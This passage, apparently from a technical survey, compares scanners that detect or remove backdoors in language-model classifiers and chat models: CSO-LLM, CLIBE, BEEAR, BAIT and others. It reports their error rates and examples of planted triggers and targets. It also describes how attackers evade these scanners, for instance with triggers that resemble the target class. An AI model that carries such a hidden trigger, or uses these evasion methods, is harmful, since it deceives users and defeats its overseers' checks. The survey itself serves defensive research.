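Here $x$ is a clean text with correct label $s$, $x'$ is a clean text that really belongs to the target class, and $\phi$ is the hidden state at the last token in a chosen layer. $M_t$ is low when the trigger pushes the model strongly towards the target. $C_t$ is high when the trigger moves the hidden state in the same direction as replacing the text with a genuine member of that class. The search minimizes

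$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z).$$

CSO-LLM lets the inversion search use the class directions but penalizes triggers that align with them, although its name suggests that it projects those directions out beforehand. In the three-coordinate example, the praise-like trigger has a cosine of 0.98 with the class difference, and the code word has a cosine of 0.19. With $\lambda=30$, the value in Li and colleagues' main experiments, the two triggers receive penalties of about 29.5 and 5.7. $M_t$ can differ by at most 2 between any two candidates, so the search would choose the code word even if it were much less effective.

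The penalty replaces an explicit blacklist of words associated with the target. A list of every token that makes the model answer "positive" on its own would probably include "seriously", which produced that answer with a probability of at least 98% in the backdoored model. The penalty separates "seriously" from real praise better than such a list would. With the penalty, "effective" (cosine 0.327) fell from 1st place to 2,354th, while "seriously" (cosine 0.100) rose from 830th to 2nd. The printed scores don't reproduce all the ranks, so the exact positions may be unreliable, but the direction of the change is clear.

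CSO-LLM can search over real tokens or free embedding vectors, adding one at a time until the score stops improving. It then drops the penalty and judges the model by the best trigger's margin, $-M_t$. With two labels, it flags the model if this margin exceeds 0.9. With five or more, it tests whether one label's margin stands out from the rest.

### CSO-LLM's results on clean and backdoored models

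Li and colleagues tested four language models with up to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, judging film reviews and sorting questions into seven topics. The totals below cover all eight combinations of model and task. A backdoored model counts as detected only if the scanner also identified the right target.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged, of 80 | Backdoored models found, of 480 |
|---|---|---|
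| CSO-LLM, searching over tokens | 5 | 448 |
| CSO-LLM, searching over embeddings | 10 | 412 |
| Token search without the penalty | 76 | 14 |
| PICCOLO | 8 | 239 |
| DBS | 54 | 164 |

The third row is the most informative because it shows the same token search without the penalty ($\lambda=0$). The search then flagged nearly every clean model and almost never identified the right target in a backdoored one.

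The comparison with the other scanners is weaker evidence. DBS flagged 68% of the clean models here but only 1 of 60 in its developers' own experiment. Li and colleagues adapted the rival scanners to these models, and a threshold set on other models may not have suited the new ones. All 480 backdoors used one of two triggers, "Tell me seriously" or the meaningless token "mb". Neither resembles a target class, so the penalty favours both.

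The embedding search made twice as many errors on clean models as the token search. Li and colleagues suspect that it does worse because nothing keeps its vectors near real tokens. A penalty on class features doesn't solve that problem, since a vector in an undefined region may also have little in common with the target class. But the embedding search was faster, taking 20 minutes on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with more than 23 hours for the token search.

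The cosine also depends on how a layer scales its coordinates. If the example model stored the third coordinate at a tenth of its size and the next layer multiplied it by ten, the model would behave exactly as before. The class part would still explain 12% of the code word's effect, but the cosine would rise from 0.19 to 0.57.

Li and colleagues therefore choose the layer separately for each model. They plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and select the layer where the trigger points most strongly away from the target class. They set $\lambda$ by running the scanner on these copies and on others fine-tuned only on clean data. This method needs no outside reference model, but if the suspect model has a backdoor, the supposedly clean copies may have it too. Tuning the scanner to pass those copies could then make it miss the real trigger.

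The penalty also needs examples of the target class. A backdoor that makes a chat model insert an advertisement has no target class, and Li and colleagues leave free-form output to future work.

### Planted triggers with ordinary features, and natural ones without

An attacker can defeat these tests by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. EX-RAY missed one backdoored competition model for this reason, though the resemblance was apparently accidental. The victim and target signs differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon.

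Li and colleagues tried the same thing deliberately. They planted "magnificent" as a trigger for "positive" in ten models, and CSO-LLM's token search still found all ten. When they used "fabulous magnificent", neither search found any, although the trigger always worked. This attack evades the scanner but makes the trigger easier to notice in use. Words of praise outside the trigger flipped a median of 42% of reviews, compared with 13% in models with the neutral trigger, and a filter for unlikely wording caught both trigger words in the poisoned reviews.

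An attacker can also train the network so that inputs with the trigger produce activations similar to those of the target class. Liu and colleagues did this to an image model with an 8-by-8-pixel trigger. They still detected the backdoored model, but they also flagged 4 of 20 clean models at moderate strengths of the attack and 13 of 20 at a high strength, presumably because they had to loosen the test to keep catching the backdoor. The moderate attacks lowered the model's accuracy by one or two percentage points, and the strong one lowered it from 89% to 82%.

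The opposite error occurs when a clean model's trigger doesn't resemble the target class. Liu and colleagues show a clean model with two nearly identical signs, where a small arbitrary pattern was enough to make the model classify one as the other. The pattern had none of the features that distinguished the signs, so EX-RAY didn't remove the false alarm. "Tomatoes" could cause the same error in a text classifier. If its effect inside the model were $(1,0,3)$, as for the code word in the example, the split would give the same result, 12% from the class part, even though nobody had planted it.

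Whether a shortcut looks natural can also depend on the defender's samples, so two defenders could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. If the defender's pictures of cows include grass, the measured class difference will include it too, and a grassy trigger will pass as natural. If the cows all stand in barns, the same trigger may look planted.

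## CLIBE and comparison with clean reference models

A scanner's score needs a baseline, because an inverted trigger with a loss of 0.2 may be unusual in one model and ordinary in another. The scanner can compare the suspected label with other labels in the same model, or compare the model with its base checkpoint, the published model from which it was fine-tuned. It can also run the same search on clean reference models for the same task and compare the results.

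### Comparing labels within one model

Comparing labels is the cheapest option because it requires no other model. The image scanner Neural Cleanse inverts one trigger per label and measures its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If $n_y$ is the norm for label $y$ and $m$ is the median of all the norms, the outlier index of the smallest trigger is

$$A=\frac{\left|\min_y n_y-m\right|}{1.4826\;\operatorname{median}_y|n_y-m|}.$$

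*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes this calculation. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to one standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags the model if the index exceeds 2, a threshold that *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) equates with 95% confidence.

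Suppose the triggers for nine labels of an image classifier have norms of 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110, and the trigger for a tenth label has a norm of 30. The median norm is 99 and the median distance from it is 6.5, so the small trigger has an index of $69/(1.4826\times 6.5)\approx 7.2$, and Neural Cleanse would flag the tenth label.

A sentiment model has only two labels. If their norms are $a$ and $b$, the median is halfway between them, so both norms are the same distance from it. That distance is also the median deviation, so it cancels in the index and leaves $1/1.4826\approx 0.67$. The index is 0.67 whether the norms are 99 and 100 or 1 and 1,000, so no two-label model can reach the threshold of 2.

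A third label makes a flag possible but unreliable. If three norms were drawn uniformly at random from a fixed range, the smallest would have an index above 2 about 25% of the time, five times the 5% error rate that 95% confidence implies.

Zeng and colleagues had the same problem with FreeEagle and MM-BD, two other image scanners that look for a label whose score stands out. For text classifiers with two or four labels, they replaced the scanners' outlier tests with the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Deciding how large a gap is suspicious requires scores from other models. Across 24 tests on dynamic backdoors, the adapted FreeEagle had an average ROC-AUC of 0.73, and the adapted MM-BD had 0.50.

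Having many labels doesn't solve the problem of natural triggers either. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger for the label "airplane" that looked like an airplane. A label that is easy to imitate can have the smallest trigger in a clean model. *Pick your Poison* instead scores a trigger by comparing its effect on the model before and after repair. A planted trigger should lose its effect, while one that looks like an airplane should keep it. This works only if the repair removes the backdoor and leaves ordinary features intact.

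### How CLIBE perturbs a model

Zeng and colleagues presented CLIBE at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They built it for dynamic triggers based on style, syntax or perplexity, and it doesn't search for a trigger. A perplexity trigger is a passage that a language model writes to continue the attacker's text. Machine-written passages tend to be more predictable than human writing, and the backdoored classifier learns to respond to this predictability.

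Fixed words or a fixed vector may not reproduce a dynamic backdoor's trigger, so CLIBE changes the model's weights instead. Zeng and colleagues reason that a dynamic backdoor depends on a group of neurons that stay inactive on clean text. A small change to the weights might activate these neurons without the trigger, and the model should then assign nearly every text to the target label.

The scanner first collects reference texts, which contain no trigger. Zeng and colleagues took these from Wikipedia articles and kept, for each label, up to 500 texts that the suspect model classified with high confidence. Texts written by ChatGPT also worked.

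For every pair of a source label $s$ and a target label $t$, CLIBE takes up to 80 texts that the model assigns to $s$ and adjusts the weights until it assigns them to $t$. It changes three weight matrices in one attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each matrix $W$ becomes

$$W'=(1+\delta)\odot W,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every column } i,$$

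where $\delta_i$ is the $i$th column of $\delta$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For BERT, CLIBE changes the fourth of 12 layers and uses $\epsilon=2$. A column has 768 entries, so a change spread evenly across it would alter each weight by about 7%. The bound works like a norm bound on an input vector, except that it limits relative changes to weights.

One term of the loss decreases as the target label's logit rises relative to the others, until it leads every other label's logit by one. Another term decreases as the texts' final vectors become more similar, and is included because texts with a planted trigger tend to have similar representations.

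The search adjusts about 1.8 million weights, so it could easily memorise 80 texts. CLIBE therefore lets the altered layer affect only the first ten token positions and fills the others with hidden states that the unaltered model computed for another text with the same label. The weight change can then succeed only if it works with many different endings.

### Measuring how evenly the change works

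CLIBE next applies the altered weights to the remaining reference texts, up to 420 per source label, and pairs each with 20 randomly chosen texts for the mixing step. For each pairing it records the logit difference,

$$LD=g_t-\max_{y\neq t}g_y,$$

where $g_y$ is the logit of label $y$. A positive value means that the target wins. CLIBE sorts these values into bins half a logit wide and computes the entropy,

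$$H(s,t)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. If every value falls in one bin, the entropy is 0. Values spread evenly over seven bins give 1.95, and values spread over eight give 2.08. CLIBE flags the model if the smallest entropy for any pair of labels is below 2.0.

Low entropy should indicate a planted backdoor because a backdoor overrides the rest of the text. Poisoning trains the model to favor the target label by a similar margin whatever the review or comment contains. If the altered weights activate that rule, texts outside the search should also have similar logit differences. A clean model has no such rule, so the search can flip its 80 texts only by combining many small effects, which vary from text to text.

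Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with two BERT models that identify toxic comments, one with a style backdoor. After CLIBE pushed both towards "non-toxic", the entropy was 1.11 in the backdoored model and 2.89 in the clean one. If the values followed bell curves, their standard deviations would be about 0.4 and 2.2 logits.

The average logit difference would be a simpler measure, but an attacker could keep it low by training the model to give the target a probability of only 0.6. Entropy depends only on how much the difference varies, not on its size. In a test with news classifiers, another statistic computed from the same values did better than entropy on RoBERTa and had mixed results on BERT. The argument for using entropy therefore depends on attackers adapting to the detector.

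Zeng and colleagues tested one such attacker, who trained the model to produce leads of 1, 3, 5 and 7 logits on four groups of triggered texts. The model didn't learn the distinction well, and its actual leads clustered around 4. CLIBE still found more than 90% of the perplexity and style backdoors and, on average, more than 70% of the syntax ones. It also found 97% of backdoors when the attacker had kept the original weights in the layer that CLIBE alters.

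This reasoning could fail for a clean model with a strong natural backdoor. If "tomatoes" activates a mechanism that overrides most reviews, a change to the weights might activate it too, and the logit differences would be similarly concentrated. Zeng and colleagues didn't test CLIBE on clean models with known natural triggers.

### The Hessian comparison and the proof

Zeng and colleagues also looked for evidence that the altered backdoored models generalize better. They forced ten clean models and ten models with perplexity backdoors towards a target, then estimated each model's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the target's score curves as the altered weights move. The sum of the squared eigenvalues was much smaller in the backdoored models, so their surface was flatter, which earlier research associates with better performance on new data.

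This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the comparison covers only one kind of trigger and curvature depends partly on how a model's weights are scaled. For example, doubling the query weights in an attention layer and halving the key weights leaves the output unchanged but alters the Hessian. Such differences in scaling are less of a concern for models fine-tuned in similar ways from the same checkpoint than for models from different suppliers.

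The CLIBE paper's theorem is about a much simpler classifier. A text is a series of random vectors centred on $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, and the trigger shifts one vector by $\mu_t$. If the two centres are far enough apart and both models fit their data well, no weight change within a certain relative size can flip the clean model's predictions for the texts, but some change within that limit flips the backdoored model's predictions.

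The proof assumes that $\mu_t$ is orthogonal to $\mu$, the same orthogonality that CSO-LLM relies on, so it doesn't cover triggers that resemble the target class. It also doesn't cover natural backdoors, because the clean data in the proof contain no shortcuts, with only $\mu$ distinguishing the two labels.

### Where clean models enter

CLIBE's threshold appears not to depend on clean reference models. Zeng and colleagues examined the usual margins of 32 unaltered news classifiers, half of them backdoored, and found that at least 90% of each model's margins lay within 2 logits of the average. They set a stricter standard for calling a distribution concentrated, requiring 95% of margins to lie within that range. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 meets this standard. Its entropy is about 2.1 when measured in bins half a logit wide, and they set the threshold at 2.0.

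CLIBE uses clean models to set the bound $\epsilon$. If the bound is too large, the search can make even a clean model give every text the same label, which lowers the entropy. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested different bounds on clean news classifiers, eight based on BERT and eight on RoBERTa, aiming for values that kept the clean models' entropy consistently above 2.0. They set $\epsilon$ to 2.0 for BERT and 1.1 for RoBERTa.

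CLIBE fixes its threshold and adjusts the search until clean models pass. This has much the same effect as fixing the search and adjusting the threshold, as other scanners do. Either way, the false-positive rate on a new model depends on how closely that model resembles the ones used for tuning.

### CLIBE's errors on clean and backdoored models

The main tests covered two architectures, four tasks and three kinds of dynamic trigger, with 40 backdoored models for each combination.

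| Classifier | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models found, of 120 | ROC-AUC, by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 2.5% | 110 | 0.971 to 0.996 |
| Restaurant reviews, BERT | 5% | 116 | 0.982 to 0.996 |
| Toxic comments, BERT | 0% | 114 | 0.968 to 1.000 |
| News topics, BERT | 7.5% | 112 | 0.929 to 0.997 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 0% | 120 | 1.000 |
| Restaurant reviews, RoBERTa | 2.5% | 117 | 0.986 to 1.000 |
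| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 10% | 105 | 0.905 to 0.958 |
| News topics, RoBERTa | 0% | 106 | 0.961 to 1.000 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as an average ROC-AUC above 0.95 and an average F1 score above 0.90. The F1 score is high only when most of the models the scanner flags really have a backdoor and the scanner flags most of the backdoored models. PICCOLO and DBS had average ROC-AUCs of 0.56 and 0.64 on the same tests. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so badly chosen thresholds don't explain their poor results.

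CLIBE flagged 3.4% of the clean models overall, but it is unclear how many models were tested. Zeng and colleagues describe dividing 120 clean models per row into three groups of 40, one for each trigger, yet they report identical false-positive rates for all three groups in every row. Separate groups would be unlikely to match every time, so the results may come from 320 clean models rather than 960.

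CLIBE did less well on source-specific backdoors, whose trigger works only on texts with a particular original label. Among BERT news classifiers with these backdoors, it detected 96% of those with a style trigger, 75% with a perplexity trigger and 58% with a syntax trigger. For the syntax trigger, its ROC-AUC was 0.758, slightly below PICCOLO's 0.781.

### Whether the reference models have to match

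A common objection to reference models is that they must match the suspect model in task, architecture and training, because each of these can change what a search finds in a clean model. Li and colleagues pointed out that a defender who has a good match may not need the suspect model at all.

CLIBE's results across tasks are reassuring. Zeng and colleagues tuned the bound only on news classifiers, then used it unchanged on reviews and toxic comments. For BERT models, the false-positive rate was 2.5% on those two tasks and 7.5% on news. For RoBERTa models, it was 4.2% on those two tasks, with most of the errors on toxic comments, and zero on news. A defender could apparently tune CLIBE on one classification task and scan models for another, with some risk on unusual tasks.

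The evidence on architecture is mixed. BERT and RoBERTa are closely related, yet RoBERTa needed a bound little more than half the size of BERT's. But Zeng and colleagues kept BERT's bound and the threshold of 2.0 when they extended CLIBE to detect backdoors that produce toxic text in generators with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In these models, CLIBE altered a different kind of layer and flagged at most 5% of the clean models in any group. When they combined CLIBE with PICCOLO to find fixed trigger phrases, however, they lowered the threshold to 1.8 after checking eight more clean models. A defender couldn't have known in advance which of these uses would need adjusted settings.

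The main experiments provide the least evidence about differences in training. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned all the clean classifiers themselves, following standard tutorials and varying little beyond the random seed, the data split and the learning rate. A supplier might train for much longer, use noisier data or start from another company's checkpoint. The style-backdoored models were also trained with a learning rate 7 to 17 times lower than that of the clean models, so some of the difference in entropy could come from the learning rate rather than the backdoor. Testing clean models trained in the same way as the style-backdoored ones would show whether it does.

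### The scan of 49 public models

Zeng and colleagues also ran CLIBE on 49 text models that other people had trained and shared on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. Three scored below 2.0 and were flagged. At the false-positive rate from the main tests, 49 clean models would produce between one and two false alarms on average, so three flags alone are weak evidence that any of the models has a backdoor.

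In follow-up tests, Zeng and colleagues gave the three models texts with perplexity, style and syntax triggers. Two of the models, which had scored about 1.9, made few mistakes. The third, a BERT model for identifying toxic comments, had scored 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the texts with a perplexity trigger. It had more than 190,000 downloads in the month before the scan.

A score that low is hard to dismiss as a borderline error, and the follow-up test uses actual text rather than altered weights. The added passages probably don't just dilute the toxicity, since the passage in one of the paper's examples repeats the original insult. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model contains a perplexity backdoor. They reported it to Hugging Face, which thanked them and recommended a discussion on its forum.

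But the evidence doesn't show how the model came to behave this way. A classifier could learn to treat machine-like text as harmless from an unpoisoned dataset in which such text was rarely toxic. To show that someone planted the rule, an investigator would need the training data, an account from the supplier, or at least a clean model trained on similar data that didn't make the same mistakes. The two models that passed the follow-up may still have kinds of triggers that it didn't test.

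### Comparison with the base checkpoint

A defender who can't find a matching clean model may still have the base checkpoint that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. The checkpoint has the same architecture and most of the same training, so it should share many of the suspect model's natural weaknesses. A trigger that affects both models equally can't come from the fine-tuning.

In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) used base models in this way to audit language models with a backdoor that makes them ignore marked passages. For each of 192 candidate pairs of markers, the audit measured the ratio of how strongly the rest of the text drew on a marked passage to how strongly it drew on a neighbouring passage of the same length. The real trigger ranked first in every suspect model, while the same tokens behaved normally in the base models. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the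 trigger's ratio was 0.395, compared with 1.43 for the next most suspicious candidate and 1.74 for the trigger in the base model.

This test works much better for checking a suspected trigger than for finding one. When Russinovich started the search from random tokens, it never found the trigger. The search also used real tokens, so the results don't show how a free embedding vector would compare in the two models.

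The comparison has two weaknesses that better candidates wouldn't remove. If the backdoor was already in the base checkpoint, both models will respond to the trigger, and the scanner may dismiss it as natural. A response that appears only in the fine-tuned model may also come from ordinary training. For example, a classifier could learn to react to "tomatoes" from its film reviews, while its base checkpoint, which was never trained on sentiment labels, wouldn't react. To rule this out, the defender would have to fine-tune the same base on clean reviews and check whether that model also reacts to "tomatoes".

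## Generative language models: BEEAR and scanners that verify the candidate

Most of the scanners so far examine classifiers, so they can search for a trigger for each label in turn. A chat model can answer with any text, and the defender doesn't know which text the attacker chose. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that makes a model answer a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best", which they count as seven tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4\times10^{31}$ sequences of that length.

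Shen, who also led the work on DBS, and his colleagues tried to avoid listing the targets by optimizing the trigger and target together, one target token at a time. They ran four optimizers, including DBS, on a Llama-2-7B model they had backdoored. All four ended at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target give a loss of 0.1. With each new target token, the trigger must produce that token as well as all the earlier ones, and the loss jumped when the search moved from one token to the next.

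A defender can instead name an unwanted behaviour, such as answering harmful requests, and search for anything that produces it. This search is much easier, but it can also succeed on a clean chat model, because a chat model has to be able to switch between answering and refusing.

### How BEEAR finds and removes a perturbation

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, use such a search to repair models. They first plotted the hidden states of six backdoored language models at the ninth of 32 layers, for prompts with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger moved the hidden states in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. One fixed perturbation might therefore imitate the trigger.

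BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first holds the weights fixed and searches for a perturbation $\delta$, which it adds to the hidden states of the last five tokens:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F(x_i,\delta),y_h\big)-\ell\big(F(x_i,\delta),y_s\big)\Big].$$

Here $F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output for the harmful request $x_i$ under the perturbation, $y_s$ is the safe answer (usually a refusal), and $y_h$ is the unwanted answer. In most of the experiments, $y_h$ is the word "Sure", because the defender doesn't know what the attacker trained the model to write.

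The second step holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to give the safe answer despite it. It also trains on ordinary prompts to keep the model useful. BEEAR then starts a new search from zero on the updated model and repeats the cycle until the model's helpfulness score settles.

The search is loosely constrained. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it adjusts five vectors of 4,096 coordinates each, or 20,480 numbers in total, to fit 150 requests at a time. The published algorithm does not bound the perturbation's norm.

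### Results on eight backdoored models

The first seven rows below give the share of 120 new harmful requests that the model answered when the prompt contained the trigger. The last row gives the number of programs with security flaws.

| Backdoored model and trigger | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
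| Llama 2 Chat, 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 60 tokens at both ends | 82.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 with poisoned human feedback, first model | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 with poisoned human feedback, second model | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The last result, zero failures in 17 programs, is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16% at the 95% confidence level. Helpfulness rose slightly in most of the models, but the attacks had lowered it first. One model rose from 3.62 to 4.23 on a ten-point test, while the original model could reach 6.37 before it was poisoned.

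A comparison with text search gives a good reason to work with hidden states. Zeng, Sun and colleagues ran the same two-step repair with a string of 12 real tokens at the end of the prompt in place of $\delta$. This cut the success rate to 7% for a planted trigger of the same length and position, but left it at 79% for a trigger at the start of the prompt. BEEAR brought both rates below 10% and took about six minutes, while the text search took more than 20 hours.

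BEEAR's main limitation is that the defender must guess what kind of harm the attacker intends. Zeng, Sun and colleagues warn that it may not work if the attacker wants the model to recommend a particular web address while the defender trains only against harmful answers. BEEAR does not restrict the form of the trigger, so it could in principle remove a semantic one, but all eight models had fixed-text triggers. An attacker might also evade BEEAR by training different triggers to move the hidden states in unrelated directions.

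### Repair without a verdict

BEEAR has no score or threshold for classifying a model as backdoored, and the existence of $\delta$ doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. Zeng, Sun and colleagues recommend BEEAR as a routine step before release and say an owner can safely apply it to a clean model. They didn't test that safety claim in their evaluation, since all eight models had backdoors.

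The search would probably find a perturbation on a clean model too, and the repair would then be a form of adversarial training. That could make the model more robust, but it could also worsen its ordinary answers, as happened to Vicuna-7B when researchers trained it against larger embedding perturbations. BEEAR's ordinary prompts offer some protection. In one backdoored model, helpfulness collapsed without them, and about 50 were enough to prevent the collapse.

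Several lines of evidence suggest that clean aligned models (models trained to refuse harmful requests) are vulnerable to such perturbations. In steering experiments, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's first token away from refusal on every held-out harmful request. Text attacks such as GCG, which uses gradients to choose real tokens, can also find strings that make aligned models comply. Every string of tokens corresponds to a sequence of embeddings, so a search over free embeddings of the same length can reach every input that GCG can, and many more.

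The planted trigger may use the same direction as a natural attack. Zeng, Sun and colleagues note that the drift they observed resembles the directions other researchers have found between complying and refusing. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored chat models, the trigger moves the internal representation of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones. An aligned model needs to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse appropriately. A test such as CSO-LLM, which relies on planted triggers avoiding natural class directions, could therefore reject a real trigger of this kind.

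The same paper adds to Hughes and colleagues' evidence that words other than the planted trigger can draw harmful answers from a backdoored model. A defender who finds a working string therefore can't assume it is the planted trigger.

### Peraton's verification stage

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, try to separate planted triggers from other effective strings by altering each string and checking whether it still works. They argue that poisoning makes a trigger tolerate some variation, whereas a string found by an optimizer depends on its exact form.

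The scanner was first tested on Llama 2 models from TrojAI that had learned unrelated pairs of phrases. In one pair, the trigger is "Ice formations in the Titlis glacier cave" and the response is a statement that an area is a suburb of Detroit. The scanner compares the suspect model with a clean Llama 2 and keeps the 600 tokens whose probability at the start of a text has risen most. It then has the suspect model continue from each of these tokens, with a few common words as context, and looks for at least five consecutive tokens that each have a probability above 0.9. Such a run suggests that the model has memorised a phrase.

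Verification has two parts. The first adds a phrase such as "Reply in English", which should hardly affect the answer to an ordinary English prompt but may stop a trigger from working, so a large change counts as evidence of a planted trigger. The second changes capitalization or inserts punctuation, for example turning "The Ice" into "The!Ice", and measures how often the model still gives the same response. The model's score is the highest rate of matching responses for any candidate.

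On 12 test models, half of them clean, this gave a ROC-AUC of 1.0. With only six clean models, even a perfect result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. Bhasin and colleagues report that the search found no candidates in the clean models, so the result provides little evidence about verification. A more thorough search, which followed 32 possible continuations at once, had a ROC-AUC of 0.97. With six models of each kind, that score corresponds to ranking one clean model above one backdoored model and making no other mistake. The error came from a harmless sequence that remained stable when Bhasin and colleagues altered it.

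A second experiment tests verification more directly, using five Llama 2 models from a competition whose organisers had planted triggers that switch off refusals. Contestants had searched for strings with the same effect, so Bhasin and colleagues could compare these with the planted triggers. A separate reward model scored how harmful each reply was. The table shows the average percentage change in that score after the researchers altered the string.

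| String and alteration | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger, phrase added | 7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 24% |
| Contestants' strings, phrase added | 136% | 28% | 78% | 141% | 54% |
| Planted trigger, characters changed | 4% | 2% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Contestants' strings, characters changed | 44% | 6% | 29% | 56% | 42% |

In every model, the planted trigger changed less than the average contestant's string. The ROC-AUC was 0.90 for added phrases and 0.84 for changed characters. But no single threshold works for all five models. With an added phrase, the planted trigger in model 4 changed by 73%, while the contestants' strings in model 2 changed by 28% on average. A defender with one suspect model could rank its candidates but couldn't tell whether the most stable one was planted.

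The effect of the added phrase also has to be interpreted differently in the two experiments, because a large change indicates a planted trigger in the TrojAI models, while a small change indicates one in the competition models. This may be because the TrojAI models continue a memorised text, which extra words interrupt, whereas the competition triggers change how the model treats the whole request. Whatever the reason, the defender has to know the type of backdoor before interpreting the test.

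All the contestants' strings came from backdoored models, so the experiment doesn't measure how stable natural triggers are in clean ones. Some are probably very stable. For example, "Respond Spanish:" should still work after someone adds "Be concise". Bhasin and colleagues suggest building stability into the search, which might recover planted triggers more accurately. But the search would then also favour stable natural triggers, so stability would no longer be independent evidence that a trigger was planted.

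This approach is of little use against semantic triggers. A style or topic has no fixed string for the first stage to recover, and the defender learns nothing about it by changing capitalization.

### BAIT's search for the target

BAIT searches only for the target, so it doesn't need to find the unknown trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Poisoned examples therefore train it to begin the target after the trigger and to continue the target once it has begun. If the target's opening words are rare elsewhere, they are enough to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger.

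Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." A defender can start the model's answer to an ordinary question with "We". The poisoned model should then tend to continue with "have kidnapped you", because it learned that sequence from many identical examples. A clean model's continuation would depend on the question.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be the target and $Q(t)$ the average probability of $a_t$ when the answer already contains $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$. Then, for $t\ge2$,

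$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned training examples, $\alpha$ is the average probability of the whole target on poisoned examples, $\beta$ is the average probability of the correct answer on clean ones, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. For a Llama-3-8B model with $\epsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

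The second term in the denominator represents ordinary text that happens to match the target. In this example it is about 0.000001, while the first term is at least 0.008, so the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. This explains why even a small share of poisoned data is enough.

The term is small because the derivation assumes that the target never occurs in clean data and that the model's errors are spread evenly over the vocabulary. Common openings break this assumption. In a Llama-2-7B model with the kidnapping target, the average probability of "have" after "We" was 0.68 over 300 or more prompts. With 20 prompts, the estimate was 0.17, below the 0.26 for "are", and a simple search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" instead of the target.

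BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting token, adding it to 20 ordinary prompts and averaging the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. If one token is clearly the most likely, BAIT selects it. If several are close, it examines those continuations one step further. If the probabilities are widely spread, it abandons the starting token. The Q-score is the average probability along the resulting sequence, and a high score indicates a backdoor.

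Across 153 language models and six types of attack, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods adapted to the same task averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in TrojAI's language-model round.

Memorised text can also produce a high Q-score. Clean models memorise licence notices, famous quotations and standard refusals, and may continue these almost word for word from the opening. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that BAIT often selected texts with a higher Q-score than the true target. It then needed another language model to judge which text looked suspicious. This judge can dismiss a licence notice, but it might also dismiss a planted advertisement, since its wording need not look malicious.

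Bullwinkel and colleagues compared BAIT with their own scanner and found that BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models in three families, less than its developers' results had suggested. These rates are best read as approximate, because they don't all match the listed numbers of models (6, 12 and 12).

BAIT's argument does not depend on the form of the trigger, so it could detect a semantic trigger that always produces the same sentence. But its main argument requires that fixed sentence and doesn't cover a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests or write insecure code, where the output differs for each prompt.

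### Microsoft's 2026 scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use memorisation to find the trigger itself. When they gave backdoored models only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, the models often wrote out poisoned training examples, including the trigger and target. The models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones.

The scanner collects 510 such outputs with different sampling settings and extracts the pieces of text that recur. It then places each piece before a few ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model. A planted trigger tends to draw little attention from the words of the question, because the model can produce the target without using the question. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and less like the model's usual answer. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best-scoring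 candidates makes the model's answers to 24 other questions much more alike.

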